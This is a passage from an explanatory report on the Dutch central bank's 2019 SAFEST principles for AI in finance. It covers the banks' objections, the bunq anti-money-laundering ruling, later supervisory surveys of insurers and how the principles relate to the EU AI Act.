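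SAFEST requires less disclosure to customers than FEAT does. Under MAS's three transparency principles, firms proactively tell customers that they use AI and, on request, explain which data they used, how the data affected the decision and what consequences the decision may have. Van der Burgt included no general duty to tell customers about AI, and they would get explanations mostly through the review under principle 8. PwC noted that European privacy law already gave people similar rights, which may be one reason for the difference. Another may be that the AFM supervises how firms treat customers.

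Singapore has since put more emphasis on managing AI risks. In October 2026, MAS issued guidelines for all financial institutions that call for clear accountability and for risk management throughout an AI system's life, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They take effect in October 2027, and firms can introduce them in phases. Firms will also be accountable for AI that third parties develop or operate for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported. These subjects overlap heavily with van der Burgt's principles on soundness and accountability, though FEAT already included accountability for bought-in models in 2018.

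## What did banks, a court and later supervisors make of the principles?

The first reactions came during the consultation, which ran from 25 July to 18 October 2019. In *AI in the Dutch financial sector* (2019), the law firm Clifford Chance called the paper "guidance", although DNB had offered only a preliminary view. Financial firms have a practical reason to treat it as guidance too, since a bank that ignores its supervisor's preliminary view may later have to explain why.

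Insurers also received a joint study of AI in insurance from the AFM and DNB that day. It set out ten considerations, some about policy, data and models, and others about customers. For example, the supervisors asked how online sales environments could encourage people to make choices in their own interest, and how AI might affect solidarity, the sharing of costs among policyholders. The AFM announced that both supervisors expected insurers to use the considerations as a starting point.

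DNB promised a report on the consultation for 2020, but none has been found. Its later publications on AI cite the 2019 paper, which suggests that DNB never issued a final version of the principles. The banks' comments are public because their association put them on its website.

### What the banks objected to

The Dutch Banking Association (NVB) sent DNB its nine-page *Response to the DNB discussion paper* (2019) on the last day of the consultation. The association welcomed SAFEST as a starting point and liked the chart that matches safeguards to an application's purpose and materiality. But it wanted DNB to use the principles mainly for discussion and not to turn them into an operational framework.

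The banks thought DNB's definition of AI was so broad that it covered anything done with a machine. The chart partly addresses this concern, because it reduces the demands on simple programs even if they count as AI. In their April 2024 report, *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision*, DNB and the AFM adopted the EU AI Act's narrower definition, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They chose it because the Act would influence later policy, and didn't mention the banks' complaint.

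NVB also argued that banks' existing risk management could accommodate AI, and that separate Dutch rules would put Dutch banks at a disadvantage. The 2019 paper was already close to this position, since principle 7 makes AI part of ordinary risk management and the paper favours international minimum standards. There is no sign that DNB ever made the principles binding. The banks wanted this outcome, but their request may not have been the reason for it.

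The sharpest disagreement was over principle 9, on defining and measuring fairness, which NVB urged DNB to reconsider. The banks expected fairness requirements to reduce performance, knew of no relevant empirical studies of the effect, and thought it too early to build fairness into the design of systems. They pointed out that many models exist to distinguish between customers, and proposed equal treatment in equal situations instead.

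Under that alternative, a lender still has to make the hard decision about which differences between applicants count. Principle 9 already gives banks a lot of room to decide that for themselves. Because the loss in performance is uncertain, it makes sense to measure it before choosing a definition of fairness, but the uncertainty is a weak reason to put off measuring fairness at all.

The two sides were closer on explainability. NVB wanted supervisors to learn more about machine learning and to accept that it can't be as transparent as the regression models banks mostly used. DNB's principles already left room for less explainable models. The banks even assumed that transparency extended to customers, which DNB's two transparency principles don't require.

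Most of the remaining objections concerned individual principles.

| Subject | NVB's objection | DNB's position |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and liquidity models | Fairness and ethics matter less here than in systems that deal with customers | Materiality covers effects on both the firm and its customers |
| Archived training data (principle 4) | Keeping it may conflict with privacy law | Stricter rules take precedence |
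| Bought-in AI (principle 5) | Large suppliers are hard to audit, and non-banks should meet the same requirements | The firm remains responsible for what it buys |
| Ethical code (principle 11) | Existing codes should cover AI | Firms need a code for AI, which could arguably be part of a general one |
| Financial well-being (principle 12) | The term has no legal definition | DNB and the AFM used the term again in 2024 |
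| Skills (principles 13 to 15) | Too much emphasis on the board | Risk managers, compliance staff and users also need training |

NVB maintained its main argument in a later position paper, *Artificiële intelligentie in de financiële sector*. It cited DNB's paper as a good overview of what Dutch banks did with AI, but did not mention the SAFEST principles in that reference.

### Van Beusekom's five tests

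Hanzo van Beusekom, a board member of the AFM, observed that the people most enthusiastic about principles for AI were often the ones who resisted regulation. In February 2019, five months before DNB published its principles, he therefore proposed five tests in AFM's *Ethics in AI, a way to avoid regulation?* to separate genuine principles from fake ones: independent oversight, a link to existing law, clear responsibilities, a practicable approach with case examples, and results that don't depend on which member of staff applies them.

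He didn't apply the tests to SAFEST, but it clearly passes two of them. DNB tied the principles to the Financial Supervision Act and made board members accountable even for AI from outside suppliers.

SAFEST partly passes the test of oversight. DNB is independent of the firms and can examine their AI under existing law, but the firms classify and review their own systems first. SAFEST does worse on practicability because the chart has no boundaries and it gives firms no threshold for an acceptable gap between groups of customers. It fails the test of consistent results because two banks could use the same credit model, place it differently on the chart, measure its fairness differently and both claim to follow the principles.

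### The work on explainable AI

DNB took up the practical questions in iForum, its programme of joint pilots. At a meeting on 18 September 2020, representatives of the banks and insurers presented their views on AI. The slides, DNB's *iPanel Derde bijeenkomst* (2020), show that NVB wanted the forum to work with the AFM and the data protection authority to clarify the requirements for explainability, transparency and fairness. The Dutch Association of Insurers, a year after SAFEST, presented its own ethical framework, with seven headings based on the European Commission's expert guidelines for trustworthy AI.

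DNB and the AFM had by then planned a study of explainability with four banks. Three banks took part in the published study. The researchers generally held one interview per institution for each use of AI, using a template that listed possible types of explanation and who might need them. They then sent the participants written feedback and discussed the findings with all of them together.

The results, which DNB published in 2021, varied greatly with the use. One bank used a simple statistical model with 10 to 15 variables to calculate the capital it needed for mortgages. More advanced AI would probably have performed better, but the bank was reluctant to go through the approval process. A new model first had to run alongside the existing one for at least three years, and the first bank to try a new method could expect to wait at least a year and a half for approval.

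Explainability had not held back the models that look for money laundering. They produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer suspicious transactions than older methods, and they showed investigators which features had triggered an alert. DNB let banks use any type of model they could explain. But it hadn't defined a sufficient explanation, so banks had little certainty about whether theirs would be accepted.

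For consumer credit, the AFM reasoned that because lenders must follow the lending standards in every case, their AI must be 100% accurate. This doesn't follow if a lender uses AI only to estimate risk and enforces the borrowing limit with a fixed rule. One of the banks already ran its new model, which used customers' transactions, alongside the traditional one, and the combination led to fewer defaults.

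The banks thought the supervisors' wish for every type of explanation could amount to micromanagement. Part of the dispute was about terminology. A supervisor may need to know who is accountable for a model, but banks could see that as an ordinary request for information, unrelated to explainable AI. The study included three banks, too few to show how common either view was. DNB also said it was not proposing new policy.

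In 2022 DNB planned to work out three of the SAFEST principles. The candidates, according to Engbers, were transparency, fairness, accountability and soundness. DNB wanted to involve the AFM and the data protection authority, and to show firms how much room they had to use AI. No finished version of the three has turned up.

### What the bunq ruling decided

SAFEST rests on the duty to run a sound and controlled business. This duty is an open norm, meaning that the law sets a goal and leaves the method to the firm. In a case under another law, DNB disagreed about the method with bunq, a Dutch online bank that used AI in its checks against money laundering. On 18 July 2019, a week before publishing the principles, DNB ordered bunq to change those checks. DNB's later decision, *Bestuurlijke boete Wwft bunq B.V.*, gives the date of the order.

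Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of their relationship with a customer. DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer about this explicitly, Computable reported. Instead, bunq gave new customers a "regular user profile" based on data analysis and AI. The profile might assume an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. If a customer's behaviour no longer fitted the profile, bunq asked questions and adjusted it.

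DNB objected that bunq was only assuming a purpose and would learn the real one after the customer had started using the account. The Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, disagreed on 18 October 2022. It held that the law prescribes no method and that a reasoned assumption could be enough for bunq to assess the risks.

DNB also lost on two related points, according to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring*. The tribunal allowed bunq to update business customers' files with information bunq already had, and rejected DNB's argument that bunq couldn't recognise unusual transactions if all its retail customers had the same profile.

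But DNB won part of the case. The tribunal agreed that bunq had failed to investigate the source of customers' money properly and had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, people whose public positions make them a higher corruption risk. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third breach, in how bunq identified the people who ultimately own or control a customer. Allen & Overy's account includes only the first two.

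Bird & Bird welcomed the ruling partly because a bank can usually learn more from a customer's transactions than from the customer's own statements. That is plausible, but the bank sees those transactions only after it has accepted the customer, which was DNB's worry.

The tribunal held only that DNB had not proved bunq's AI screening method unlawful, as reported in Silicon Canals' *Amsterdam’s bunq wins AML appeal against DNB*. DNB could therefore still win a similar case with better evidence. The lawyers' accounts don't mention SAFEST, but the tribunal's reasoning probably matters for it. If a bank refused to make the comparison between its AI and a conventional model that principle 3 recommends, DNB could not rely on the principle alone and would have to show that the bank was failing to control its risks.

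A bank that is free to choose its method can still be fined for using it badly. In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for not properly following up on warning signs in four high-risk customer files between January 2021 and May 2022. As of December 2025, bunq's appeal was pending, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

### Supervision after SAFEST

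In their 2024 report, DNB and AFM said that existing standards apply whatever technology a firm uses. A bank has to control the risks of its AI because it has to control its risks in general, and a lender may not let a customer borrow too much, whether a person or a model makes the decision. But the supervisors expected to clarify some standards, preferably at European level. For example, European rules require the estimates in banks' capital models to be "plausible and intuitive", which the estimates of an accurate machine-learning model may not be.

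The acronym SAFEST doesn't appear in the report, and the 2019 paper appears only once, in a "see also" at the end of a footnote that mainly cites the joint insurance study. That citation is the only documented link between the two. The supervisors also wrote that they demand more as AI becomes more important to a firm's decisions and its potential consequences grow, which closely resembles the 2019 chart. But supervisors routinely adjust their demands to the risk, so the resemblance doesn't show that they took the idea from SAFEST. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow summarised the two documents side by side, but the blog made that connection itself.

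DNB's thinking on fairness had changed since principle 9. By 2024, DNB and the AFM saw firms' differing interpretations of fairness as a problem and wanted common frameworks. Several institutions had also asked for shared definitions.

The report also includes a March 2023 survey of 2,256 members of Dutch households, in which 62% said they would view financial firms' use of AI more positively if someone supervised it. This supports the 2019 argument that finance depends on public trust, although only 6% had a good idea of how much their own bank used AI.

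DNB then questioned 36 insurers in 2024 and interviewed some of them. According to AMweb's *DNB vertelt over belangrijke eerste inzichten na AI-onderzoek onder verzekeraars*, it advised insurers not to limit risk control to the systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. A faulty claims model can cost an insurer money even if few duties apply to that model under the Act.

A further survey, published in January 2026, found that almost 80% of large and medium-sized insurers used at least one AI application in their regular business at the beginning of 2025, compared with 21% of smaller ones (Houthoff, *Relaxation of remuneration rules, AFM Agenda 2026, DNB on insurers’ AI use*, 2026). DNB found that insurers didn't always document their decisions fully or check well enough whether AI still worked as intended. It now expects them to record development choices before they use an application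 that could create prudential risks, and to monitor its performance afterwards.

Both expectations resemble SAFEST, which included documentation and performance monitoring. But when DNB asked insurers which principles they had considered, it asked about those of the European insurance and pensions authority. Slightly more than 70% had taken them into account. According to its *Toezichtkalender verzekeraars 2025*, DNB also intended to elaborate on European guidance where necessary. It had apparently replaced its own 2019 principles with European ones.

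### The AI Act and DNB's role

The EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Firms that use AI for these purposes must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, and assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. SAIG, a company that offers AI certificates, notes that systems used purely to detect fraud fall outside the credit category.

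Under SAFEST, a firm judges for itself how material an application is. The Act removes that choice for the uses it lists, so a small lender must follow the rules even if it considers its credit model immaterial. Car insurance is not on the list, even if the pricing model is important to the insurer. DNB and the AFM encourage firms to follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily for unlisted uses like this.

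The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the wider package, the Digital Omnibus, on 7 May 2026. Separate EU consumer credit rules, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, give borrowers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. This right is close to principle 8, though there is no evidence that it came from DNB.

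Deciding who would enforce the Act in Dutch finance took longer. In 2024, DNB and the AFM expected to divide the work as they divide the rest of financial supervision. In February 2026, Houthoff still considered it uncertain whether DNB would get a role. By June, SAIG described both authorities as the designated supervisors, but the designation was probably not yet final, because the consultation on the Dutch implementing law had closed only on 1 June.

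DNB can examine AI under its existing powers. It planned another survey of insurers for 2026, with closer investigations possible in the second half of the year. The European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for prudential supervision of the largest banks, including their use of AI, but has no supervisory role under the Act. A large Dutch bank with an AI credit model will therefore answer to the ECB for the model's soundness and to a national authority for compliance with the Act.
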